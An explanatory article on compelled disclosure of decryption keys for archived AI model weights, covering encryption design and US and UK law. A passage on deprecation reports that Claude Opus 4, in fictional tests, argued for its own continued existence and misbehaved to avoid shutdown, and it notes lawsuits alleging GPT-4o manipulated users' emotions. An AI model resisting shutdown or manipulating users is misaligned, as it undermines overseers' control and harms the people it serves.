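# Compelled disclosure of decryption keys for archived AI model weights

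## Encrypted archives, their keys and the orders that can reach them

A key disclosure law lets the state require someone to hand over the key or password to encrypted data, or to decrypt the data and hand over the contents. Most people who have faced such demands were individuals with a locked phone or laptop. AI laboratories hold encrypted copies of models they have withdrawn from service. These models were expensive to create, some could do harm if the wrong people obtained them, and one laboratory has promised to keep its own for as long as the company exists. Anyone able to decrypt the copies could be ordered to do so. The legal powers behind such an order, chiefly in the United Kingdom, the United States and France, mostly predate the archives, so it takes some work to determine how they apply.

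### What is in the archive

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. The journalist Goldman (2025) writes that people often liken them to the model's brains. Training sets these numbers, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them on whatever the user types. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

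A judge can name a file of weights in an order, and an officer can copy it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with know-how, which is scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and generally can't be isolated as a single digital artifact. Running a model also requires its architecture (the order and layout of the arithmetic) and software that implements it, so an authority with only the weights of a closed model might need more help.

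A model described as retired may still be in use. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a deprecated model as one that still works but that the company no longer recommends, and a retired model as one that no longer answers requests. Yet *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 and kept it available to every paying user of its chat site. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* told developers that they could still reach it through the API, the interface by which outside programs call a model. The weights of such a model may be in an encrypted archive and, at the same time, unencrypted in the memory of working servers.

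### Why laboratories keep old weights, and what they have promised

Storing the files is cheap, but Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company retires models because the cost of serving them to the public grows roughly in line with the number on offer. The same document lists four drawbacks of retirement. Researchers can no longer compare older models with newer ones, and some users lose a model whose character they valued. The third drawback is a safety risk, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, and its aversion to shutdown led it to misbehave when testers left it no other option. Anthropic thinks a gentler form of retirement may reduce that risk. Fourth, the company considers it possible, "most speculatively", that models have morally relevant preferences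 or experiences that retirement affects.

Another reason to keep old weights, which Anthropic doesn't list, is that they may be needed as evidence. Families have been suing OpenAI since August 2025, and seven suits filed together that November allege that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). An expert who wants to rerun the model as it stood on a given date needs the weights of that version. American courts can punish a litigant who destroys relevant material, though whether particular weights are relevant would depend on the case.

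On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. It also undertook to interview each model about its development and use, and to keep the record alongside the weights. In January 2026, Anthropic published a second version of this commitment in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have. This version allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, but also goes further than the first by saying that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist.

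In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi said the November commitments went a step beyond anything seen at other laboratories. OpenAI has come under pressure to match them. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked it to publish the weights of one version of GPT-4o or, if it made no decision on that, at least to promise publicly not to delete them. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded by 11 October.

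Some people who care about model welfare doubt that storage does much for models. The essay *Model weight preservation* welcomes the precedent but argues that the case for a direct benefit is weaker, and raises more philosophical difficulties, than it first seems. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to how laboratories retire models, on the ground that many of the models show a strong aversion to it.

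Anthropic could obey an order to decrypt the weights without breaking its promise to preserve them, because decrypting a copy leaves the original intact. The only legal demand the constitution provides for is a demand to delete them. The promise also means there will be weights to demand, whereas a laboratory that had deleted its old models could truthfully answer that it had nothing to hand over. If the archive is to outlive the company, another person or organisation, called a custodian, will have to hold the means of decrypting it.

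### How the lock works

Encryption uses a key, which is a string of random bits, to turn readable data (plaintext) into unreadable data (ciphertext). A common key length is 256 bits, which allows about 10^77 possible keys, so nobody will find the right one by trying them. Reading a two-terabyte archive of encrypted weights therefore depends on having the 32-byte key.

Large storage systems rarely rely on one key alone. The usual arrangement has two layers, and Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* sets out the steps. Applied to an archive of weights, they run as follows:

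1. The owner's computer generates a data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. A separate key service encrypts the data key with a second key. Engineers call this "wrapping" the data key.
3. The owner stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights and keeps no bare copy.
4. To read the weights later, the owner sends the wrapped data key to the service, which unwraps it and sends it back. The owner's computer then decrypts the weights.

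The second key never leaves the key service, which does not handle the weights themselves (Google's accepts inputs of at most 64 kibibytes). Someone who takes the disks therefore gets both the ciphertext and the wrapped data key but cannot decrypt either. The second key is in effect the archive key, because whoever controls its use can open the archive.

In a careful installation, the second key sits inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates keys internally and performs operations with them on request. The module has no command for revealing a key unencrypted, so decryption depends on having permission to make the request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as a change from "knowing the key" to "having authorization". Their paper covers systems that run models and leaves backups out of scope, but the point also applies to archives, as does their example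 of an attack. In it, an intruder takes over the administrator's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights, edits the access policy and decrypts the weights. A court could order the administrator to make the same edit. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline until someone needs it. This would delay an authority with a valid order but would not stop it, since somebody can still switch the service on.

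A key that exists in a single device dies with the device. An archive meant to last for decades needs a backup of the second key, and a plain copy in a safe would undo much of the protection. The standard answer is to divide the key into shares, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the owner wants any three of five custodians to be able to open the archive, a threshold written as "3 of 5". The owner treats the key as a number *k*, picks two random numbers *a* and *b*, and forms the curve

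f(x) = k + ax + bx²

The first custodian receives the value f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(5). Three points fix a curve of this type, so any three custodians can reconstruct it and read off f(0), which is *k*. Two points do not. For every possible value of *k* there is exactly one such curve through both of them, and two custodians who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. (Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, which makes that last statement exact.)

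If a key is split among five custodians so that any three can reconstruct it, an order served on one of them yields a share that is useless by itself. This protection ends when the key is used, because the ordinary version of the scheme combines the shares on one machine, and whoever controls that machine then has the whole key.

### Remembered passwords and keys in devices

Much of the law on compelled decryption developed around passwords. A password exists in someone's memory, so officers cannot seize it and can only get it from an unwilling person by making that person speak, type or write it. The person may also claim, truthfully or not, to have forgotten it.

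Nobody remembers a 256-bit key in a hardware module, and very likely nobody has ever seen it. Employees may therefore be unable to obey an order to "disclose the key", though they can easily obey an order to use it. Officers can seize the module, but it should not work without the right credentials. Forgetting is a poor excuse where the system logs who decrypted what and when. Access can still depend on memory, since an administrator may need a passphrase to log in, and a custodian may need a PIN for the smart card that stores a key share. The older arguments about passwords apply in those cases.

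### What an authority can demand, and from whom

An authority can ask for the key, the plaintext, or technical help. A demand for the key is usually the most intrusive, because a key opens everything encrypted under it, including files unrelated to the investigation. With layered encryption, one key can wrap many data keys, so surrendering it might open every retired model in the archive, whereas surrendering a single unwrapped data key opens one model. A demand for plaintext is narrower in principle. A phone's owner, for example, might produce three relevant messages and keep the rest private. But a model's plaintext is its weights, so a laboratory that produces them gives up the entire asset. Technical help includes editing an access policy, bringing an offline key service back up, or writing software to get round a protection, and an authority can seek it from people who hold no key.

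Whether a demand can be resisted depends on who receives it as well as what it covers. A suspect may be able to invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, the right not to supply evidence against oneself, but countries disagree about how far it covers decryption. Finland exempts suspects from its duty to hand over passwords. India's equivalent power extends to any person in charge of a computer resource, with up to seven years in prison for noncompliance. A witness who has done nothing wrong has less basis for invoking the privilege, and American law denies it to companies altogether. Because a company can act only through people, an order may name an employee who controls the credentials but doesn't own the data, and that person can then face conflicting demands from the court and the employer.

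Outside providers differ in what they could disclose. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the operator of the machines stores and runs an encrypted model that it cannot read, because the key service releases the key only to hardware that has passed a cryptographic check. Such an operator could surrender little beyond the ciphertext. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the most convenient place for the key service is the same cloud company that hosts the model. If a laboratory chooses that arrangement, one provider holds both the encrypted model and its keys, and an authority may need to compel only that provider.

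A warrant authorises officers to search a place and take what it describes, and usually requires the occupant only not to interfere. A subpoena orders a person or company to testify or to produce documents or other things. A statutory notice, such as the British disclosure notice, is a written demand that an official can issue under legislation that also sets the penalty for refusal. Civil discovery is the stage of a lawsuit before trial when private parties must give each other relevant material. Contempt is a court's power to fine or jail someone who disobeys its order.

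### Seizure and decryption as separate steps

An authority that wants to read an encrypted archive against its owner's will needs both the ciphertext and the key, and it often needs a different legal power to obtain each. A warrant may let officers seize the disks, but in most legal systems it does not oblige anyone to decrypt them. For that, the authority must obtain a notice or a further court order, possibly against a different person in a different country. This second step can fail even after the seizure succeeds, but an authority entitled to retain the ciphertext can wait for a custodian to change their mind or for the law to change.

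More simply, an authority can order the company to produce the weights in readable form, which leaves the company to retrieve and decrypt them. This works only if the company can do both, and a laboratory that still serves a "retired" model to customers would struggle to argue that it cannot.

The separation also lets the owner make the archive permanently unreadable by destroying every copy of the second key, which is as effective as wiping the disks and takes only a moment. A laboratory that did this after receiving an order would risk punishment for contempt or for destroying evidence. If it did so before any order, and had no legal duty to keep the weights, it might break no law, but it would break any promise it had made, like Anthropic's, to keep them.

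## Company records and the privilege against self-incrimination in the United States

An American laboratory can fight a subpoena for archived weights on grounds such as breadth or burden, but it can't refuse on the ground that the weights would incriminate it. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution provides that no person "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself", and for more than a century the courts have taken "person" in that clause to mean a human being. The staff who would retrieve and decrypt the weights are human beings, and most of the litigation has concerned people in their position. Judges settled the main rules in disputes over ledgers and tax papers, before encryption was an issue, and those rules still govern most people who hold an archive key for an American company.

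### Why a company cannot refuse

The U.S. Supreme Court's leading decision, *Braswell v. United States* (1988), traces the rule to *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). Hale, a corporate officer, refused to give his company's papers to a federal grand jury. Because he already had personal immunity, he argued that the company had its own privilege. The Court held that it did not, reasoning that a corporation owes its existence and powers to the state, which may therefore demand to see its books.

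Five years later a company president named Wilson tried to withhold volumes of company letters because they would incriminate him personally. He lost too, since the volumes belonged to the company and he would have had to give them up if someone else had taken over as president. In a companion case the Court held that it made no difference whether the subpoena named the company or the person keeping its records.

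In *United States v. White* (1944), the Court extended the rule to a labor union. Unions don't owe their existence to the state, so the Court dropped that argument and asked whether an organization was so impersonal that it represented its members' common interests rather than their private ones. People who keep such an organization's records do so as its agents and can't invoke their personal privilege to withhold them. *Bellis v. United States* (1974) applied the same reasoning to a dissolved three-partner law firm whose financial records were still held by one of the former partners.

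This rule, known as the collective entity doctrine, covers partnerships and unions as well as corporations, and the federal appeals court in New York has since applied it to a traditional trust. If a laboratory gave an archive key to a law firm or a foundation for safekeeping, the recipient would very likely have no more privilege than the laboratory.

### Handing something over as a form of testimony

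Individuals have more protection for their own papers, but it is limited. *The Fifth Amendment's Act of Production Doctrine*, a Federalist Society overview, explains that the privilege covers only information that is compelled, incriminating and testimonial. Existing documents usually fail this test. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the tax authorities demanded from taxpayers' lawyers the working papers that accountants had prepared for the taxpayers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege did not protect the contents, because nobody had forced the accountants to write them. The contents of a weights file are likewise unprotected, because the laboratory trained the model voluntarily before any subpoena arrived.

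Under the act-of-production doctrine, people may be able to refuse to hand over subpoenaed documents if the act of producing them would itself help to convict them. By producing documents, they admit that the documents exist, that they have them, and that they believe these are the ones the subpoena describes. The taxpayers in *Fisher* lost because the authorities already knew that the lawyers had the papers, and the accountants could authenticate them, so the government would have learned almost nothing from their production. The Court called the papers' existence and location a "foregone conclusion", which gave the exception its name. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld the claim of a sole proprietor called Doe, after the lower courts found that producing his business records would give the government useful information about their existence, possession and authenticity.

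The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000) showed how much the exception depends on what investigators know in advance. Webster Hubbell had pleaded guilty to mail fraud and tax evasion and promised to help the Whitewater investigation. In 1996, while he was in prison, the prosecutor subpoenaed 11 broad categories of his documents. Hubbell invoked the privilege, the prosecutor produced an order granting him immunity, and Hubbell handed over 13,120 pages. The prosecutor then used their contents to bring new tax and fraud charges, arguing that this respected the immunity because a jury would never need to hear where the papers had come from.

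The Court ordered the indictment dismissed. Hubbell had needed to use the contents of his own mind to decide which papers fitted the 11 categories, much as if he had answered a long list of questions. The Court compared this to telling an interrogator the combination of a wall safe, and contrasted it with surrendering the key to a strongbox. The papers' existence was also not a foregone conclusion, because the prosecutor had no prior knowledge of them and could not establish it by saying that businessmen always keep such records.

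A subpoena for the weights of a named model would require much less thought from the recipient. The public knows that the model exists, and Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights implies that they exist too. Someone who held a copy could therefore hardly argue that handing it over revealed that the weights exist. It might still reveal that this person had them, which would matter a good deal if the government suspected theft.

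### Braswell's two companies

Randy Braswell had run a business dealing in equipment, land, timber, and oil and gas interests since 1965. He incorporated it in 1980 and the next year formed a second company, with himself as the only shareholder, to own the first. Mississippi law required three directors, so his wife and mother served alongside him, but neither had any authority over the business. In August 1986 a federal grand jury subpoenaed Braswell, as president, for the books of both companies. He didn't have to testify and could give the records to the agent who served the subpoena.

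Braswell accepted that the companies had no privilege and that the contents of the books were not protected. Relying on *Fisher* and *Doe*, he argued that handing over the books would be testimony by him personally and would incriminate him. The government assumed this was true in arguing the case. If Braswell had never incorporated, he would have had the right to try to prove it, as Doe did.

Braswell lost by five votes to four. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned for the majority that a company can act only through people, and that anyone who takes custody of its records takes on a duty to produce them. Production is then the company's act, so a custodian who claims the privilege is in effect claiming it for the company. The majority also worried that allowing the claim would hamper law enforcement, since evidence of corporate wrongdoing is usually in corporate files.

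Braswell had suggested two ways to spare the custodian. The company could appoint someone else to find the records, but the majority replied that if only the original custodian knew where they were, and could refuse to help, the substitute would have to search without knowing where to look. Prosecutors could instead give the custodian immunity for the act of production. They would then bear the heavy burden of proving that all their evidence against the custodian came from independent sources, which the prosecutor later failed to do in *Hubbell*.

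Because production is the company's act, the Supreme Court limited what prosecutors may do with it. If they later try the custodian, they may not tell the jury that he or she received the subpoena and delivered the documents. They may show that the company produced them, and the jury may conclude that the documents are genuine and that the company had them. If the defendant held a prominent position in the company, the jury may also infer that he or she had the documents or knew what was in them. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a custodian could refuse after showing, for example, that he was the company's only employee and officer, so that a jury would inevitably work out who had produced the records.

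Justice Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, thought the limit undermined the majority's own argument. If production were really the company's act alone, there would be no reason to hide from the jury who had performed it. The government had also told the Court that it often names an individual in a subpoena to be able to compel that person to comply, which is hard to reconcile with treating the individual as a mere agent. Kennedy would have recognised the privilege and left prosecutors to grant the individual immunity for the single act of producing the records.

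The ruling left an older protection in place. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union officer told a grand jury that he didn't have the union's books and refused to say where they were. The Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding against him because an organisation's agent must hand over its records but need not incriminate himself by speaking. A custodian who has a key share in a desk drawer may therefore have to surrender it, while one who has mislaid it may be able to refuse to say where it went if a truthful answer would be incriminating.

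### Small companies and the case for overruling the doctrine

The question in the footnote reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in an Arizona tax investigation. In 2017 a grand jury subpoenaed the financial records of 12 businesses in which one person held an interest. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Francisco, Zuckerman and colleagues) identifies that person as the sole shareholder of two of them, both law firms that had failed to pay over employment taxes withheld from staff. The owner argued that a jury would inevitably know who had produced the records.

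The court refused to make an exception. *In re Twelve Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2018), a summary from the legal publisher Justia, gives the holding in broad terms: the custodian of a collective entity's records can never use the Fifth Amendment to resist a subpoena for them. The judges also thought that an exception would have little practical effect, because *Braswell* already lets a jury infer from a defendant's senior position that he or she had the documents. Once the jury has drawn that inference, it hardly matters who delivered them. Every other federal appeals court to consider the question had reached the same conclusion. A laboratory therefore gains no protection on this point by moving its archive key to a company with a single employee.

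The owner asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Braswell*, and some scholars would like it to. Maclin, in *Long Overdue* (2021), points out that the Fifth Amendment protects any "person" and doesn't distinguish people by where they work. He argues that even if a corporation has no privilege, its president or treasurer may still have one. He considers it a legal fiction that officers waive their rights by taking the job, and cites a line of cases in which the Court held that a person's occupation does not weaken the privilege. He also thinks the doctrine conflicts with the privilege's common-law history. By the time Maclin wrote, all the justices who decided *Braswell* had left the Court, and two of the current ones, Thomas and Gorsuch, had shown interest in returning to what they take to be the Amendment's original meaning.

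The owner's lawyers relied instead on recent Supreme Court decisions recognizing corporations' rights to political speech, in *Citizens United* (2010), and to religious exercise, under a federal statute. The Ninth Circuit doubted that these decisions affected the doctrine and said that *Braswell* bound it in any case. Francisco and colleagues, for the government, added that *Citizens United* built on a long line of cases protecting corporate speech, whereas the Court had denied corporations the privilege against self-incrimination since 1906. They also argued that *Fisher* and *Hubbell* concerned individuals acting for themselves.

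These are good reasons to deny the privilege to companies, but Maclin's main complaint concerns the people who work for them. The courts still answer that complaint by citing Rehnquist's theory of agency and the needs of law enforcement, and I doubt a reader persuaded by Kennedy's dissent would find that sufficient.

Even if Maclin's view prevailed, a laboratory would still have to produce its archived weights, because the dissenters in *Braswell* agreed that companies have no privilege. The laboratory would have to act through an employee who could produce the weights without incriminating themselves.

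### Custodians who leave

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether people who have left a company but kept some of its records can claim the privilege. In a 2025 law review note, *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine*, Raush counts three courts that allow it and two that don't.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, sided with former employees in 1983, in the case of a company's former president who had kept copies of its documents and was subpoenaed more than a year after leaving. The court reaffirmed the rule in 1999 for three officers who had resigned during an investigation, two of whom had produced documents on the company's behalf before leaving. It reasoned that once the job ends, the person is no longer the company's agent, so any production is personal. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, agreed in 1995, as did the Third Circuit in a 1997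 footnote.

The Eleventh Circuit held the opposite in 1992. A former bank employee had taken copies of the bank's documents to prepare for a possible prosecution. The court ordered their production, reasoning that company records remain company records whoever has them, and that a different rule would plainly shelter people trying to frustrate a grand jury. The D.C. Circuit had already applied similar reasoning to government records held by a former Secretary of Housing and Urban Development.

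Raush sides with the former employees, which seems the better reading of *Braswell*. The majority's central claim was that the custodian's act is the company's act, and that is hard to maintain when the custodian no longer works there. The answer is less clear if the laboratory has closed. In *Wheeler v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court made the officers of a dissolved corporation produce its books because dissolution hadn't turned the books into private property. The Second Circuit gives *Wheeler* little weight because it considers the test used there to have been replaced by *Fisher*. Courts in different parts of the country could therefore disagree about whether someone who still holds a defunct laboratory's key can invoke the privilege.

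A former custodian who wins this argument must still satisfy the act-of-production doctrine. Raush describes an antitrust case in which a former employee told FBI agents about emails with superiors, and the agents then served a subpoena for "all documents" related to the investigation. The Ninth Circuit found the subpoena too broad because the agents had specific knowledge only of the emails. The government could get that kind of specific knowledge from a laboratory's register of key shares. If the register showed that a departing employee had received share number four and never returned it, the government could argue that the share's existence and location were a foregone conclusion. The government could also seek a search warrant or, if the employee had taken the share improperly, consider prosecuting the employee for theft.

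### Passcodes on a bank's phones

Unlike these cases, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Huang et al*, decided by a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania (Kearney, 2015), involved a secret that existed only in employees' heads. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the US financial markets, had accused two data analysts at the bank Capital One of insider trading. The bank owned their work phones and any company documents on them. It let employees choose their own passcodes and, for security, asked them not to keep records of the passcodes. The analysts returned the phones when they left, and the bank gave them to the SEC, which couldn't unlock them and asked the court to make the analysts identify the passcodes.

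The SEC argued that the analysts were custodians of company records and that *Braswell* settled the matter. Kearney agreed that they couldn't block production of the bank's documents, but he held that the passcodes the SEC had asked for were not company records. The bank hadn't assigned or tracked them, and only the analysts knew them. That was enough to decide the point, so he didn't need to rule on the status of former employees. He also rejected the SEC's argument from the foregone conclusion exception. The SEC could show that each analyst had been the only user of a phone, but it had no evidence that any of the documents it wanted were on the phones.

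In *Fifth Amendment protects passcode on smartphones, court holds*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Orin Kerr objected that Kearney had focused on the wrong knowledge. Revealing a passcode implies that a person knows it, whatever the phone contains, and the SEC already knew who had used which phone. Kerr soon partly changed his mind in *A revised approach to the Fifth Amendment and obtaining passcodes*, also published there, accepting that the exception applies only to acts and so can't justify an order to state a passcode. His original argument would still apply to an order to enter the passcode without revealing it, because that is an order to act.

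Kerr remained unsure whether stating a passcode is incriminating at all. The privilege covers any "link in the chain" of evidence, but this could mean either a fact that itself helps to prove guilt or something that merely leads investigators to such facts. A four-digit passcode would normally only lead to them. *Hubbell* gives some support to the second, broader reading, because it protected the witness against the use of leads from his compelled testimony.

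A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and no later ruling appears to have directly followed or rejected Kearney's treatment of employees' passcodes. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *BYOD Policies and Criminal Investigations* (2020) still described it as unclear whether an employee could refuse to unlock a device holding company records when no one else could unlock it. The answer depended partly on the state, because courts were also divided over whether suspects could be compelled to unlock their own phones.

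### What this implies for archive keys

A key that exists only inside a company's hardware security module is very different from the analysts' passcodes. The company owns the key and controls its use, and there is no private thought for the Fifth Amendment to protect. A court can order the company to decrypt the archive, and the employee who approves the request acts as the company's agent. If several administrators can approve it, one person's refusal need not delay decryption.

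A key share that the laboratory has issued to a custodian, for example on a smart card, also differs from the passcodes in *Huang*, because the laboratory assigned it and presumably recorded who has it. The custodian would have to return it on leaving, much as Wilson would have had to give up the company's books. No court seems to have decided whether a key share counts as a company record, but a current employee would probably have to surrender it. Under *Braswell*, prosecutors could not then tell a jury that this employee had surrendered it. But if the card works only with a PIN that the custodian chose and never disclosed, an order for the PIN would raise the same issue as *Huang*.

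A password that only one administrator knows comes closest to Kearney's facts, but the administrator would still need a real fear of incrimination. Being able to open an archive is not a crime, and a commercial model's weights would rarely be evidence against the person who looks after them. An administrator suspected of smuggling out a copy would have a much stronger claim to the privilege.

The government could also seek an order requiring the administrator to log in without disclosing the password. Under Kerr's approach, it would need to show that the administrator knew the password, which access logs might prove. Kearney would also require evidence of what the password protected. The SEC had no such evidence, but a laboratory has probably supplied it if it has publicly promised to preserve its models and keeps an inventory of the archive.

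Even if an administrator validly claimed the privilege, the laboratory would still have to comply. Arnold & Porter warn that an employee's refusal can weaken a company's claim to have cooperated and, in some civil cases, allow a court to infer wrongdoing by the company. Some employers may therefore require staff to unlock devices on request, which could force an employee to choose between the job and the privilege. The government can remove the privilege by granting the administrator immunity. Under *Hubbell*, that immunity can seriously hinder a later prosecution of the same person, but this matters little if prosecutors want only the weights.

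## Disclosure notices in the United Kingdom since 2000

Part III of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA) lets British authorities serve a disclosure notice on anyone they reasonably believe to have a key to encrypted data, and makes it a crime to disobey. The recipient can be a company or an individual, and need not be a suspect. Parliament wrote this power specifically for decryption, whereas American prosecutors who want an archive decrypted have to adapt general tools such as the grand jury subpoena. Part III did not come into force until October 2007.

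Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 concerns data that somebody can already decrypt. The government uses technical capability notices, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, to make a company keep or build the ability to decrypt.

### Getting the encrypted data

Each notice under Part III must describe particular "protected information", meaning electronic data that nobody can readily read without a key, so an authority can't collect keys just in case they prove useful. The data must have come from a lawful source or be likely to do so. *Investigation of electronic data protected by encryption etc*, the amended text of sections 49 to 51, lists the possible sources. Officers may have seized or inspected the data under a statutory power, or intercepted it. It may have come from authorised surveillance, informants or requests for communications records, or from someone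 with a legal duty to supply it. The police, the intelligence services, the National Crime Agency or the tax authority may also have obtained it lawfully without using a statutory power, for example because somebody volunteered a copy.

A notice can cover data that an authority does not yet have but is likely to obtain, so police who planned to seize a laboratory's disks could prepare the notice in advance and serve it during the search. Seizure and decryption would still be separate legal steps, but both could happen on the same day. An authority that cannot lawfully obtain the disks cannot use Part III to demand their key.

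### What the authority must believe

Whoever gives the notice must believe, on reasonable grounds, that:

1. the recipient has a key to the data;
2. a notice is necessary for a purpose that the Act allows;
3. the demand is proportionate to what it is supposed to achieve;
4. it is not reasonably practicable to get the data in readable form without a notice.

The Act allows notices for three main purposes: national security, preventing or detecting crime, and the economic well-being of the United Kingdom. The crime need not be serious, and the recipient need not have committed it, so a notice can go to a bystander who has the key. Section 49 also allows a notice when a public authority needs it to exercise a statutory power or perform a statutory duty effectively, so a regulator that is not investigating any crime could use one.

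The practicability condition gives a cooperative company some protection. If a laboratory would produce a readable copy in response to an ordinary request or court order, an authority would struggle to explain why it needed a disclosure notice. But the authority doesn't have to exhaust every alternative. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court for complaints about surveillance and related powers, warned against turning "not reasonably practicable" into a requirement of complete impossibility in *KNZ v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2025), a dispute over a phone.

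### Who gives permission and who receives the notice

Schedule 2 of the Act determines who can permit a notice. The *Annual Report 2017* of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees these powers, summarises the rules. In England and Wales, an authority can apply to a circuit judge or to a district judge in a magistrates' court. In Scotland it applies to a sheriff, and in Northern Ireland to a county court judge. If the data was obtained under certain ministerial warrants or an authorisation to interfere with property, that warrant or authorisation may itself include permission to give a notice, in which case the authority does not need to apply separately to a judge.

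A code of practice, which the government revised in August 2018, also requires an authority to get written advice from the National Technical Assistance Centre (NTAC), a government unit that helps investigators with encrypted data, before serving a notice. The authority must keep a central record of its applications, the advice it received, the notices it gave and whether the recipients complied. IPCO's inspectors can examine these records.

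A disclosure notice must identify the data, the purpose and the rank or position of the officials responsible. It must also state what the recipient has to disclose and in what form, and allow a reasonable time to comply. The government can contribute to the recipient's costs.

If an employee has the key and the company or a colleague also has it, the authority must normally serve the notice on a senior officer, meaning a director, manager, company secretary or someone similar. It can serve an employee only if it cannot practicably serve a senior officer or a more senior employee. An authority should therefore not usually start with the engineer who runs a laboratory's key service. A comparable rule applies to partnerships.

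The authority may serve someone else in special circumstances, if serving the proper person would defeat the purpose of the notice, for example when there is good reason to fear that the directors would destroy the key. The rule does not protect custodians outside the company. If a laboratory had given a key share to a retired judge, the authority could serve the judge without approaching the laboratory's board.

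### Readable data or the key itself

Someone who has both the encrypted data and the means of decrypting it must produce the data in readable form. Section 50 lets that person hand over a key instead, but normally leaves the choice to them. A laboratory with a working archive could therefore produce the weights and keep the archive key.

The Act treats data as intelligible once it is restored to its condition before encryption. The laboratory would therefore comply by producing the decrypted model weights, even though no official could read them in the ordinary sense. The notice would not oblige the laboratory to explain the weights or write software to run them.

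The recipient of a notice must disclose a key if they don't have the encrypted data, or can't decrypt it without another key that they don't have. Both are usually true of a custodian with a single key share. A laboratory could also have to disclose its key if the police had removed its only copy of the archive. If they had copied the disks and left the originals, the laboratory could produce plaintext instead.

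People with several keys to the same data need to disclose only enough of them to make it readable, and they may choose which. A laboratory that uses layered encryption could therefore disclose the unwrapped data key for the model named in the notice and keep the archive key in its hardware module.

Section 51 lets the authority require a key instead of plaintext. The person who permitted the notice, or someone with equivalent power, must direct that only disclosing the key will satisfy the notice. For a police request, a chief officer must also expressly permit the direction. The person giving the direction must believe that, because of special circumstances, accepting plaintext would defeat the purpose of the notice, and that requiring a key is proportionate. They must consider what other data the key would open and any harm to the recipient's business. Police forces and several other agencies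 must report such a direction to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner within seven days.

An authority might seek a direction if it suspected that a laboratory would alter the weights before producing them. Small changes to billions of numbers are hard to detect, but an authority that decrypted its own seized copy would know that nobody had edited the file since the seizure. The laboratory could probably still choose to give up the data key for one model, because a person whom a direction obliges to disclose a key has the right to choose which one.

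### Key shares and keys held by others

Section 56 defines a key as "any key, code, password, algorithm or other data" that, "with or without other keys", allows access to the encrypted data or "facilitates" making it intelligible. The PIN for a custodian's smart card plainly counts, as does an administrator's password for the key service.

A single key share very probably counts as a key too, although it is useless without the others. The definition includes anything that "facilitates" decryption, and a share exists only to reconstruct the number that decrypts the data. A custodian could object that the share itself never decrypts anything, but that argument is weak under this wording.

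The custodian could do better by challenging the need for the notice. If decryption requires three of the five key shares, an authority that can reach only one custodian will find it hard to show that the demand is necessary or proportionate, unless it has a realistic plan for obtaining the other two shares it needs.

Section 49 may leave a gap for custodians who approve decryption without holding part of the key. Some hardware modules accept a request only when several people have digitally signed it. A Section 49 notice cannot demand a key that is intended only for making electronic signatures and has never been used for anything else. A custodian whose smart card only signed approvals could argue that its key was exempt. The exemption protects only the signing key, so a company that could gather enough approvals from its own staff would still have to produce the weights.

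Under the Act, a person also possesses a key if someone under their control has it, so long as that control extends to the key. A laboratory therefore possesses the keys that its administrators hold for it. It may also possess a share of a key held by an outside contractor, if the contract lets the laboratory decide what the contractor does with that share. A laboratory does not possess a key held by an independent trustee merely because it pays the trustee's fees, since payment alone does not give it control over how the trustee uses the key.

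People also possess a key if they have an immediate right to access it or to have someone supply it. If the laboratory has given all five shares to outsiders but can recall any share on request, it legally possesses every share, and an authority could serve a notice on the laboratory alone. Because the right must be immediate, the laboratory has a good argument that it doesn't yet possess the shares if the custodians need only release them after it becomes insolvent or an independent panel agrees. A right to receive the shares after 30 days' notice is harder to classify, since the laboratory could give notice whenever it liked.

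A third part of the definition covers keys in anything that a person has a statutory power to detain, inspect or search. It mainly concerns officials and would rarely affect a private custodian.

### Refusing to comply, or having lost the key

Section 53 makes it an offence to knowingly fail to make the disclosure a notice requires. The ordinary maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both. In national security cases the maximum prison term is five years, as the Court of Appeal's *R v S and A* (2008) records, and Parliament later extended this higher maximum to cases involving indecent images of children. A magistrates' court can impose a shorter sentence. A company can only be fined.

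If someone accused of refusing to disclose a key says they never had it, the prosecution has to prove that they did. If it shows that they had the key at any time before the notice, the court will presume that they still had it afterwards. A laboratory's register of key shares could be that proof against everyone listed in it.

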